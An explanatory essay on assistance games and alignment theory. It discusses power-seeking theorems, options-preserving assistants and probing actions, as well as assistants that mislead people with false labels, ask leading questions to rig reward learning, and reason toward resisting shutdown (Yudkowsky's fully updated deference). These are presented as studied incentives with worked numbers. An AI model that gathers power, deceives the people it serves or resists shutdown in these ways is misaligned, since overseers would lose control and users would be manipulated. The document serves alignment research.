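The assistant leaves the wildflowers alone because of V̄, the best it could do for the woman, averaged over what she might want. V̄ measures what the assistant can achieve, not what she can achieve herself. In the delayed-specification game, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli assume that her only act is to announce her goal and that this never changes the world directly, so the game does not model her own abilities.

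Suppose a woman goes away for a month. When she returns, she will ask her assistant for one of three jobs, which are equally likely and worth 30 points each to her. The assistant can't do a job it hasn't prepared for, and each preparation loses 1 point:

| Job she may want | Preparation | Who can do less in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof | Get access to her savings | She, if the account is in the assistant's name alone |
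| Sell her late father's flat | Get sole authority to sign for it | Her brother, who also had it |
| Restore the boat | Hire the only boatbuilding tools in the village | The neighbors |

Each preparation gives a one-in-three chance of 30 points, an average of 10, so the assistant makes all three and expects 30 − 3 = 27. To be able to serve any of the three goals, it collects money, legal authority and tools, though it will use only one of them.

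Suppose the bank also offers an account in the assistant's name alone, which subtracts half a point instead of 1 because there are fewer forms. The assistant can pay the roofer from either account, so it chooses this one and expects 27.5. V̄ is the same for both accounts, even though the woman can't spend her own savings for a month if they are in the assistant's name.

### Why most goals favor open options

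Agents with fixed goals also gather options. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and ask when the best plan for a goal also increases the agent's power.

Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18.

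Turner and colleagues count in this way when they say that "most" reward functions favor an act. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to states. If one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any reward function that favors the smaller branch into one that favors the larger. The larger branch is therefore favored in at least half of the reassignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the figure to three-quarters for staying on in a toy environment, and suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

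*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves theorems only for agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and the most widely applicable theorems also require the agent to care only about long-run average reward. The theorems count every reassignment of rewards to states equally, although people don't pick goals that way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but leave open when an agent that increases its own power reduces anyone else's.

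In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems don't support the fear that machines will disempower humanity. Even if power helps with most goals, agents may not pursue it, or may not pursue a catastrophic amount of it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

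A fixed-goal agent keeps its options open only if its goal is one of the many that need them. An assistant that does not know a person's reward has a more direct reason to gather options, because V̄ is part of its objective whatever the person turns out to want. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since the assistant weighs each preparation against everything else the person may care about. It would leave the boat tools alone if it expected her to mind the neighbors' loss by more than 9 points.

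The theorems also imply that most goals favor avoiding shutdown, while the off-switch game gives the assistant a reason to accept it. The results are compatible because the assistant accepts shutdown when the woman's decision is evidence that staying on would be bad for her. A power cut isn't evidence of that, and neither is her brother pulling the plug because he dislikes the noise, so the assistant has a reason to prevent both.

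### Stopping other people from closing options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, studied an agent rewarded both for its current task and for staying able to do an unknown later one. They noticed that this agent also has a reason to interfere with events, including other people's actions, that would make later tasks harder. In their example, a diner at a conveyor-belt restaurant will eat a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating it would rule out every later task that involves the dish, so the agent takes a detour to remove it from the belt.

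Their two-state calculation shows how little it takes. Let F₀ be the probability that the later task needs the dish uneaten, F₁ the probability that it needs the dish eaten, and γ the discount factor. If the agent holds on to the dish, it can do the first task at once and the second one step later. If the diner eats it, only the second remains possible. Interfering is therefore better whenever

F₀ > (1 − γ)·F₁

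With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the diner's lunch unless it is about 99% sure that nobody will need the dish uneaten.

An assistance game already handles the version of this problem in which the diner is the woman herself. Suppose eating the dish is worth 3 points to her if she is hungry and −3 if she is saving it, and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, seeing her reach for the dish raises the assistant's confidence that she is hungry to 95%, and it lets her eat. But a stranger reaching for the dish gives the assistant no evidence about what she wants. If there is an even chance that she will want it later, when it would be worth 3 points to her, taking it from him is worth 1.5 points on average, and the assistant counts the loss of his lunch only if it matters to her.

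Krakovna and colleagues address this with a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline since the start, and it gets credit for a later task only if both could still do it. If the agent would need n steps to reach the goal and the imagined agent n′, the credit in a deterministic world is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The imagined agent has no sushi, so the agent earns nothing by saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world no plan earns more of this credit than the baseline, which removes the incentive to interfere. They leave worlds with chance events to future work.

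In their gridworld, the agent without a baseline took the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. When a small neural network estimated the credit instead, the agent without a baseline took the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode, and the agent with one took it 0.05 times. The baseline didn't make the agents any worse at avoiding their own side effects.

However, the filter treats a diner's lunch and a disaster alike. In the flooded garage, the letters would be ruined if the assistant did nothing, so it would get no credit for saving them. The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase. If the agent compares each act with doing nothing from the present state, as attainable utility preservation does, it has no reason to shut the door, because once the door is open the vase breaks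 by default. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, which does give it a reason to shut the door. But under that comparison, an earlier gridworld agent put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt.

### When the person's own options count

A defender of assistance games can reply that the woman may want control over her affairs, so the prior can include that preference. Suppose that, with probability q, losing access to her savings would bother her by 20 points. Because the joint account sacrifices only half a point, the assistant chooses it whenever q exceeds 2.5%. If the bank offers only the account in the assistant's name, access is worth 9.5 points, and the assistant takes that account unless q is above 47.5%.

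The assistant can have reason to keep the woman's options open even if she doesn't value control for its own sake. In the full assistance game, unlike the delayed one, she can act on the world as well as speak. She knows what she wants, so anything she can do for herself may raise the reward they share. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she comes across a painting worth 30 points to her and has to pay on the spot, with no time to reach the assistant. Locking her out of her savings then loses 3 points on average and saves only half a point on forms, so the assistant chooses the joint account because it expects her to use it well.

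This reply works when she can do something better herself than the assistant could on her instructions. If she can phone from the gallery and the assistant can pay within seconds, her own access adds nothing and the cheaper account is again the better choice. If the assistant also expects her to spend carelessly, her access counts against the joint account. In general, if every possible goal has a best joint plan in which she only speaks, the assistant gives up no expected reward by taking away her other options. More situations are like this as an assistant becomes faster and more capable. The value of her ability to act for herself falls, leaving the value of her ability to tell the assistant things.

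Past that point, a designer who wants the human to keep control has to build that in explicitly. One way is to choose a prior that gives enough weight to the possibility that she values control for its own sake. If the prior gives that possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule.

### Aiming at the person's influence directly

Designers can also make the person's options the assistant's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a robot that maximizes a measure of people's power to achieve many possible goals, without forming beliefs about their actual ones. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues for leaving out actual goals because they change and behavior doesn't fully reveal them.

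In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how strongly her actions influence what happens later. If she is equally likely to choose any of four actions, and each leads to a different outcome, her action carries 2 bits of information about the outcome. It carries none if the assistant arranges things so that all four lead to the same outcome. Empowerment usually means the most information her actions could carry under any behavior. Myers and colleagues instead measure the information her actions carry under her actual behavior and add it up over time with a discount, which they call effective empowerment. An assistant with this objective has a reason to leave the woman's savings in her hands, whether or not it thinks she would spend them well.

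They also prove a link to what she gets:

√E ≤ (β/e)·J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person achieves, β is how reliably she chooses, and e is about 2.718. For a given β, quadrupling E doubles the least that J can be. The theorem assumes that:

- she is noisily rational for some reward function;
- that reward function is a random draw from a flat distribution over all the ways of valuing states;
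- some pair of plans gives every state a chance of being reached;
- the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The flat distribution is effectively a prior over θ, so the guarantee depends on a prior even though the method never uses it. It also makes J an average over people with every conceivable goal, so the actual woman's reward could fall while J rises. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that maximized their options might try to prevent this.

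In their simpler experiment, a simulated person walks to a goal while the assistant moves obstacles out of the way. With two obstacles, their method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method, and with five or more it did better. In the cooking game Overcooked, it earned the highest reward in all three kitchens. In the most cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the person's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. The reward-inferring assistant didn't clearly beat the random one in any kitchen, so outperforming it is weak evidence against inferring goals. None of the tests used real people.

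*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to language models that help with code. The assistant writes the longest continuation that is predictable enough according to a model, then stops, leaving the design decisions to the programmer.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface that gives a person broad influence over things nobody cares about to one that lets her reach every goal she might have. For example, a panel that sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colors gives her 10 bits of empowerment, while four buttons that fetch the four things she might need give her only 2. She would still have 2 bits if the buttons were rewired so that each fetched the wrong thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude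 that only a measure of whether she would attain her possible goals gives positive guarantees.

Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that maximizing empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but would still give an agent an incentive to interfere. They couldn't see how to define a version of empowerment that avoided this.

Other people lose options too. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small gridworlds with movable boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal, and measured how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. They used 100 layouts for each level of ability:

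| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are larger than chance would likely produce. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise around the user's goal and freezes him to remove that noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already assumes a randomly moving bystander when it estimates the user's influence, so it gains less from freezing him. It still harmed bystanders in about a quarter of the layouts, sometimes by failing to act. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner.

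To address this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and the designer had to decide how much each person's influence should count.

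## Information-gathering actions that have effects of their own

An assistant that keeps options open because it doesn't know what someone wants also has a reason to find out. An information-gathering action, or probe, is an act the assistant chooses at least partly for what it will reveal about her goals, but it also has effects of its own. In most of the examples so far, the assistant has phoned her or read a faded label, which affected her little, but other probes affect her more.

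Take the box in the garage again, with an 80% chance of junk and a 20% chance of letters. This time the owner is at home. The assistant has several ways to learn what the box is worth to her, listed here roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

- watch her for a month and see whether she ever goes to the box;
- ask her;
- carry the box to the gate and see whether she carries it back;
- start loading the box onto the truck in front of her and see whether she objects;
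- hide the box, so that the truck seems to have taken it, and see whether she is upset.

Suppose a probe gives the right answer with probability q, whatever is in the box. If the assistant then discards the box only when the answer is "junk", it earns 0.8q × 10 − 0.2(1 − q) × 30 = 14q − 6 on average, against 2 for discarding the box without looking. The value of the information is the difference, 14q − 8, which is above zero once q passes 57%. The assistant also has to subtract the harm h that the probe itself does:

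net gain = (14q − 8) − h

With invented figures for accuracy and harm, the five probes compare like this:

| Probe | Right | Value of information | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for a month | 70% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Ask | 95% | 5.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Carry it to the gate | 85% | 3.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Start loading it | 95% | 5.3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Hide it | 90% | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 |

All five beat discarding the box without looking, and asking is best. But if the owner tends to answer "whatever you think", so that her replies are right only 75% of the time, asking gains 1.5 and carrying the box to the gate is better.

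The assistant and the owner share a reward, so they would agree about this if the assistant had the harm and the probabilities right. Suppose it has never seen her frightened, and puts the harm of loading the box at 0.5 instead of 3. It then starts loading because it expects to gain 4.8, more than from asking. If the harm is really 6, she would have been better off if it had thrown the box away without looking. A probe looks worthwhile to the assistant but is a loss to her whenever the information is worth more than the harm the assistant expects and less than the harm she suffers.

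An assistant that is too uncertain makes the same kind of mistake. If the evidence justifies only a 2% chance of letters, asking improves the decision by less than 0.1, but interrupting her causes a loss of 1. An assistant that still assumes a 20% chance expects to gain 4.3, so it asks. A designer who makes an assistant more uncertain to strengthen its incentive to defer will therefore also make it probe more.

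Even when the assistant has judged everything correctly, the owner may resent its question. She already knows what is in the box, and four times out of five it is junk that the assistant would have thrown out anyway, so the question only interrupts her. She might still agree beforehand that the assistant should ask, much as people agree to fire drills.

The harm usually happens once, but the assistant can use what it learns many times. If the owner's feelings about one box determined what to do with ten, the information from starting to load that box would be worth 53, which would outweigh a harm of 6 or even 50. An assistant that expects to serve someone for years therefore has its strongest reason to do something drastic at the start, when it knows her least and is most likely to misjudge the harm.

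### A car that tests other drivers

Robots can already plan actions that provoke a reaction in order to learn from it. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a self-driving car that tests whether a nearby driver is paying attention. Besides watching her, the car edges into her lane, brakes slightly in front of her or inches into an intersection, because an attentive driver will react differently from a distracted one. Most earlier systems only watched the driver and updated their estimate.

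The car starts with a probability that the driver is attentive. For each maneuver it could make, it predicts what each type of driver would do, using a reward function that the researchers fitted to people's driving in a simulator. (To model distraction, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions.) It then works out how sure it would be after seeing the reaction, and scores the maneuver as

score = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × ordinary driving reward

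H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0.69 when the two types are equally likely, 0.33 when one has a 90% probability, and zero when the car is certain. A maneuver that takes the car from an even split to 90% therefore adds about 0.37 to the reward. The driving reward, which is weighted by λ, includes avoiding collisions.

This score differs from the value of information in the garage example, where an answer has value only if it could change a decision. The label that was right 55% of the time had no value there, but reading it would still reduce entropy a little. A car that maximizes the entropy term has a reason to unsettle a driver even if it will take the same route either way. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the driver's state is not the end goal, and that they have not solved how to balance learning it against the rest of the task.

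In the test, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than those of a car that only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. The probing car also backed off when the driver was distracted, by returning to its own lane, braking less, or reversing to make room.

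That caution matters because the probe is most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to detect. Suppose edging into the lane causes a harm of 0.1 with an attentive driver and 20 on average with a distracted one. If 2% of drivers are distracted, the expected harm is about 0.5. If 30% are, it is about 6. The car has to weigh the harm using the belief it holds before the probe, so if it assumes 2% when the true rate is 30%, it will underestimate the expected harm about twelvefold.

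The car also does not serve the person who bears this risk. In an assistance game between the car and its passenger, the other driver's fright counts only to the extent that the passenger cares about it, as with the diner who loses his sushi.

Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether drivers would tolerate being probed. They also assumed that a driver's style stays the same, though they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive after being provoked. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found in driving simulations that probing improved on passive learning, but it also used a fixed model of the human and left changing behavior to future work. The problem grows as cars begin to talk with people. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that a vehicle that can clarify requests, explain maneuvers and adapt to the response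 becomes "an active participant in shaping the human behavior it observes". Findings about drivers' attention and trust may then no longer apply, depending on how the vehicle got its observations.

### Changing what the person sees

An assistant can also learn about someone, or guide her, by controlling what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which each player may see things the other doesn't. An act interferes with the person's observations if another act would have had the same effect on the world and on the reward while giving her strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first by blurring it or deleting parts of it, in the same way whatever the state of the world.

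An assistant that shares the human's reward often has a reason to give her more information. Suppose it installs software, which works half the time, and she then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. If she can't tell whether it worked, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant switches on a log that shows whether the installation failed, she runs the experiment only when it will work, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant reveals its own failures. An assistant trained only to earn good ratings from her can get higher ratings by hiding the error message.

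Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which a perfectly aligned assistant interferes with what the human sees. In a fairly benign one, a woman wants to install one of ten versions of a program. Some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones will work but can't tell her. It can only delete entries from the list she sees, so it deletes the versions that won't work, and she installs any that is left. In every best pair of plans for this game, one for her and one for the assistant, the assistant deletes entries.

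Each deletion takes information away from her, but if she knows the assistant's habit, the short list is more useful than the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore judge interference by the assistant's whole plan as well as by single acts, and prove that at least one best pair of plans for her and the assistant never interferes in the whole-plan sense. If the assistant has no private information, or can tell her everything it knows, at least one best pair avoids individual deletions too.

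The assistant can also interfere to find out what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two machines on a shared computer cluster that both run on ordinary processors and differ only in brand. Getting the brand she likes is worth 1 point. Later the assistant will have to choose for her between a machine with ordinary processors and one with graphics processors, where the right choice is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. It has no idea which she would want. It can relabel one of today's machines as a graphics machine and see which she picks.

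If all her possible tastes are equally likely, the payoffs come out like this:

| Today | Her choice today | Its choice later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows her the true labels | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant relabels one machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| It shows the true labels and she tells it her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If the labels are true, she picks the brand she likes, and the assistant doesn't learn which kind of machine she wants. The false label makes her pick reveal this, but she gets the brand she likes only half the time. She could reveal it without a false label if she and the assistant had agreed on a code, such as "the left machine means graphics", but Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that a person would override her own preferences to send such a signal. The simple remedy is to let her tell the assistant. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both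 players can send each other messages, there is a best pair of plans in which she chooses naturally and the assistant never interferes.

The honest plan is better by only half a point, though, so the false label becomes the best plan again if a question subtracts more than that from the reward. Emmons and colleagues have such cases in mind, where an assistant makes many decisions for someone and asking about each would be a nuisance. A designer who penalizes questions to spare the person interruptions therefore gives the assistant a reason to mislead her, unless the designer also penalizes misleading her. The example has no such penalty, although she might stop trusting the labels once she found out. An assistant that couldn't ask would mislead her anyway unless the reward function put that harm above 4.5.

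Even when the assistant can send messages, it still has one reason to interfere, which is that the person makes mistakes. For example, a woman has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The better one is equally likely to be worth 7 points or 1, and the worse one is worth 0. The assistant can give her the full manual, which has the exact values, or a summary that only names the better setting. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 and has the manual, she seldom chooses wrongly when 7 points are at stake, but she does so 27% of the time when 1 point is at stake. With the summary, she knows only that the better setting is worth 4 points on average, and she chooses wrongly less than 2% of the time. She gets 3.86 points on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

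In this example the assistant prefers the summary only if the person is reliable enough, with β above about 0.77 (a higher β means less noise in her choices). Below that, she gains more from knowing when 7 points are at stake than she loses on the small choices. The summary's advantage is small and shrinks toward zero as she approaches perfect rationality. It also depends on a model in which she errs because little is at stake, not because the manual is long.

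Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper who picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for two of them and can hide products from her. When she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for her, which raises her average from 1 to about 1.21. If she always picks the visible product that looks best to her, she averages 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 if the assistant hides the product it rates lowest, and 1.21 if it hides four. If the assistant sees nothing that she doesn't, every product it hides makes her worse off.

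All this interference is good for the shopper because the assistant is assumed to share her reward and play optimally. Emmons and colleagues warn that a real assistant may do neither. The shopper can't easily tell whether the assistant hid a product because it was bad or because the assistant misjudged her.

### When the learner can steer what it learns

In an assistance game, the person's goals, θ, are fixed before play begins. The assistant can choose which evidence to collect, but if it updates by Bayes' rule, it can't expect that evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses, because its expected posterior equals its prior. If a designer instead defines what the person wants as whatever some procedure reports, such as her next answer, the assistant can raise its score by influencing the report.

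Suppose the garage assistant's designer told it to treat the owner's "yes" as proof that she wants the box gone. If the assistant asks neutrally, she answers correctly 95% of the time. If it asks "You don't want this dusty old thing, do you?", she still agrees 95% of the time when the box holds junk, but she also agrees 60% of the time when it holds letters, because she is embarrassed.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Score the assistant expects | What the owner gets on average |
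|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77% | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Leading | 88% | 8.8 | 4.0 |

This assistant asks the leading question. An assistant that treats her answer as evidence about θ, and accounts for how people respond to leading questions, prefers the neutral question because it learns much less from a "yes" to the leading one.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values from people could deliberately influence the answers it receives. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words, pose hypothetical cases that tend to draw the response it is aiming for, or bribe and threaten people. It could also take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

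In Armstrong's main example, an agent thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it expects the answer "cake" if it asks which is right. If it asks, it bakes a cake and scores 1. If it doesn't, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The agent already knows what the answer would be, but its values change only when it hears it.

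Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics: whatever the agent does, the average of its future probabilities for each theory must equal its present probability. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must then value cake already, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. The condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard one, but doesn't yet know which is which. It expects to score 1.5 by making whichever turns out to be easy. If somebody is about to tell it "the right option is the hard one", it will avoid hearing this because it would then score only 1, even though its average probability for each theory is 50% either way. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on any fact the agent might learn, including which option is easy, and wonders whether that is too strict to be useful.

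He also proposes a cruder fix that compensates the agent for changing its values. Suppose the agent expects 40 points under its present values if they never change and 10 points under the new ones. When the values change, the designer subtracts 10 from the agent's score and adds 40, so the agent has no reason to block or hurry the change. But it also has no reason to ask anyone what its values should be, and it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present values.

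*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R, given the agent's history (everything it has done and seen).

- The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in.
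- It is unriggable if the reward function the agent will end up with is the same on average whatever plan it follows.
- It is riggable if some plan changes that average.

Writing μ for a possible environment and h for the history, an uninfluenceable process has the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over environments μ

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one only reveals a fact. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother to get 10 instead of 1. Even if asking her also loses 1 point, whichever career turns out to be right, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her is the worse choice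 under both reward functions.

If the parents' answers are independent and each is as likely to be "banker" as "doctor", the choice of parent doesn't change the probability of either career, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career. An agent can exploit an influenceable process even if it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white in a chess game and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win, whichever side it plays. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

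Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a small grid, with money one step from the start in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. Each step lost 0.1. In one version both parents would answer "doctor", and the agent could predict this. But the learning rule gave the two careers equal probability until the agent asked, so going straight for the money had an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, and the agent never asked. Under the correct reward function it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9 by picking up the stethoscope.

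In another version, the parents' answers were independent, and the mother's was correct. The agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected an average reward of 5.2 but actually earned 2.45.

They fix this by defining the reward function as what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default plan, which here is going straight to the mother. With this rule, the grid agent went straight for the stethoscope. The same idea applies to an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write it itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what people would have written had they never switched it on.

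The repair is demanding because the designer has to settle the default plan, and what counts as asking or as a parent, before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable. This is a problem for assistance games, which are attractive because the person can correct the assistant as it works. In theory, the game avoids the problem because her corrections are only evidence about a fixed θ. For this to hold in practice, the assistant's model of her answers has to account for whatever it did to get them, and its actions must not change what she wants. The second condition fails if, for example, a driver becomes aggressive because a car keeps nudging her.

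### What a question takes from the person

Asking is usually the gentlest probe that works well, but a question can be irrelevant, badly timed or too much work to answer.

Several reward functions often fit a person's choices equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much this matters for a particular use. They find the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across the remaining reward functions, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that use. Suppose the garage owner has made it clear that she values her letters at either 30 or 300. If the assistant is deciding whether to throw them away, the uninformativeness is zero, because it should keep them in both cases, and asking for the exact figure would only bother her. If it is insuring them, the best guess is 165, which could be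 wrong by 135, so the question is worth asking. The measure considers only the worst case, whereas an assistant with a prior could skip a question about a possibility it thinks unlikely.

Shah's pie-making robot asked about wormy apples only once it had found some, which spares the person needless questions. But an assistant that waits can leave a person too little time to respond. Suppose a car may have to hand the wheel to its passenger. An early warning loses 1 point for interrupting her, but she then handles the situation correctly 95% of the time. If the car warns her only at the last moment, she succeeds 60% of the time, and a mistake loses 20 points. If the car will need her with probability p, the early warning loses 1 + p points on average and the late one loses 8p, so the car should warn her early when p is above 1/7. Feng proposes judging such vehicles by whether the driver understands,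 relies on the car appropriately and can do what is required in time. Timing also affects how informative an answer is, since a tired person may agree to almost anything.

Assistants for writing and programming mostly don't ask open questions. They propose a change, and the person accepts or rejects it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, treat each proposal both as help and as a probe. They assume that a larger change takes more effort to judge, so she may reject a good one because it is too much to check. Their formula for the chance that she accepts is

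P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [gain − ρ × g(d)]))

The gain is how much better the result would be for her, d is the size of the change, and g gives the effort of judging a change of that size. The weight ρ measures how much that effort deters her, and κ measures how decisively she responds. In their illustration the gain equals d, the effort is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The last column below gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely her response would reveal ρ.

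| Size of change | Chance she accepts | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

She will probably accept a small change whatever ρ is, and almost certainly reject a huge one, so neither response reveals much. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative size of change is always one she is more likely to reject than accept. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will miss these more informative proposals.

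One planner, tested on simulated users, considers how each possible response would change its beliefs before it makes the next proposal. When large changes were hard to judge, it reached the user's preferred result in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a planner that looked only one step ahead. When large changes were easy to judge, it had no advantage. In a test with only two proposals per run, it always opened with a partial step to see how the user would respond. It then reached the preferred result 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for planners that proposed a final result at once. But the other result was nearly as good, with a value of 4 to the user compared with 5 for the preferred one, and the average value rose only from 4.53 to 4.73.

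In this model, the user's effort matters only because it might lead her to reject a proposal. Her reward is the value of the final result, with nothing subtracted for the hours she spends checking proposals. The planner therefore avoids making a long proposal that it expects her to refuse, unless the refusal would be informative. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant does subtract a penalty for the reading and answering it requires of the user. Even a modest penalty of that kind for each extra proposal would cancel the 0.2 points that probing gained in the two-proposal test.

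## Fully updated deference, or what happens once the assistant has learned

An assistant asks less as it learns what a person wants. The garage assistant stops phoning once it is about 97% sure what is in a box, and an assistant that manages someone's affairs for years will become sure enough to stop asking about most of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the problem starts much earlier. He argues in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, that an assistant has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything, as long as it expects to learn what people want.

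### The argument in numbers

Yudkowsky first grants the case for an uncertain assistant, then adds an option that the case leaves out. His argument has six premises:

1. The assistant wants to serve people's true goal and doesn't know which of several candidates that is.
2. Whichever candidate is true, people on their own will pursue it and do fairly well.
3. No single outcome does well by all the candidates.
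4. What people do and say depends on the true goal, so the assistant can find the goal out by watching and asking.
5. An assistant that knows the goal can serve it better than people can on their own.
6. Finding out costs less than that advantage is worth.

Premises 1 to 3 give the assistant a reason to accept shutdown, because people will serve the true goal better than it would by acting on its current beliefs. If premises 4 to 6 also hold, the assistant does better still by staying on, learning the goal and then pursuing it.

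Suppose there are three equally likely goals, each worth 1 if somebody serves it fully and 0 otherwise, and that people reach 0.6 unaided. Let c be the assistant's total loss from learning, including delay, mistakes along the way and the time people spend answering its questions.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Picks one goal and pursues it | 1/3 |
| Accepts shutdown | 0.6 |
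| Stays on, learns the goal, then pursues it | 1 − c |

Shutdown easily beats guessing, but it beats learning only if c is more than 0.4, which would be very high for an assistant that can simply ask.

In Arbital's example, the assistant initially leans toward goal 1, then sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence that goal 1 is wrong, which leaves goals 2 and 3 at 50% each. A guess is now worth 0.5, so shutdown still looks better than guessing. But the programmers have also ruled out one of the three goals without the assistant having to ask, and one more question would settle which of the other two is right.

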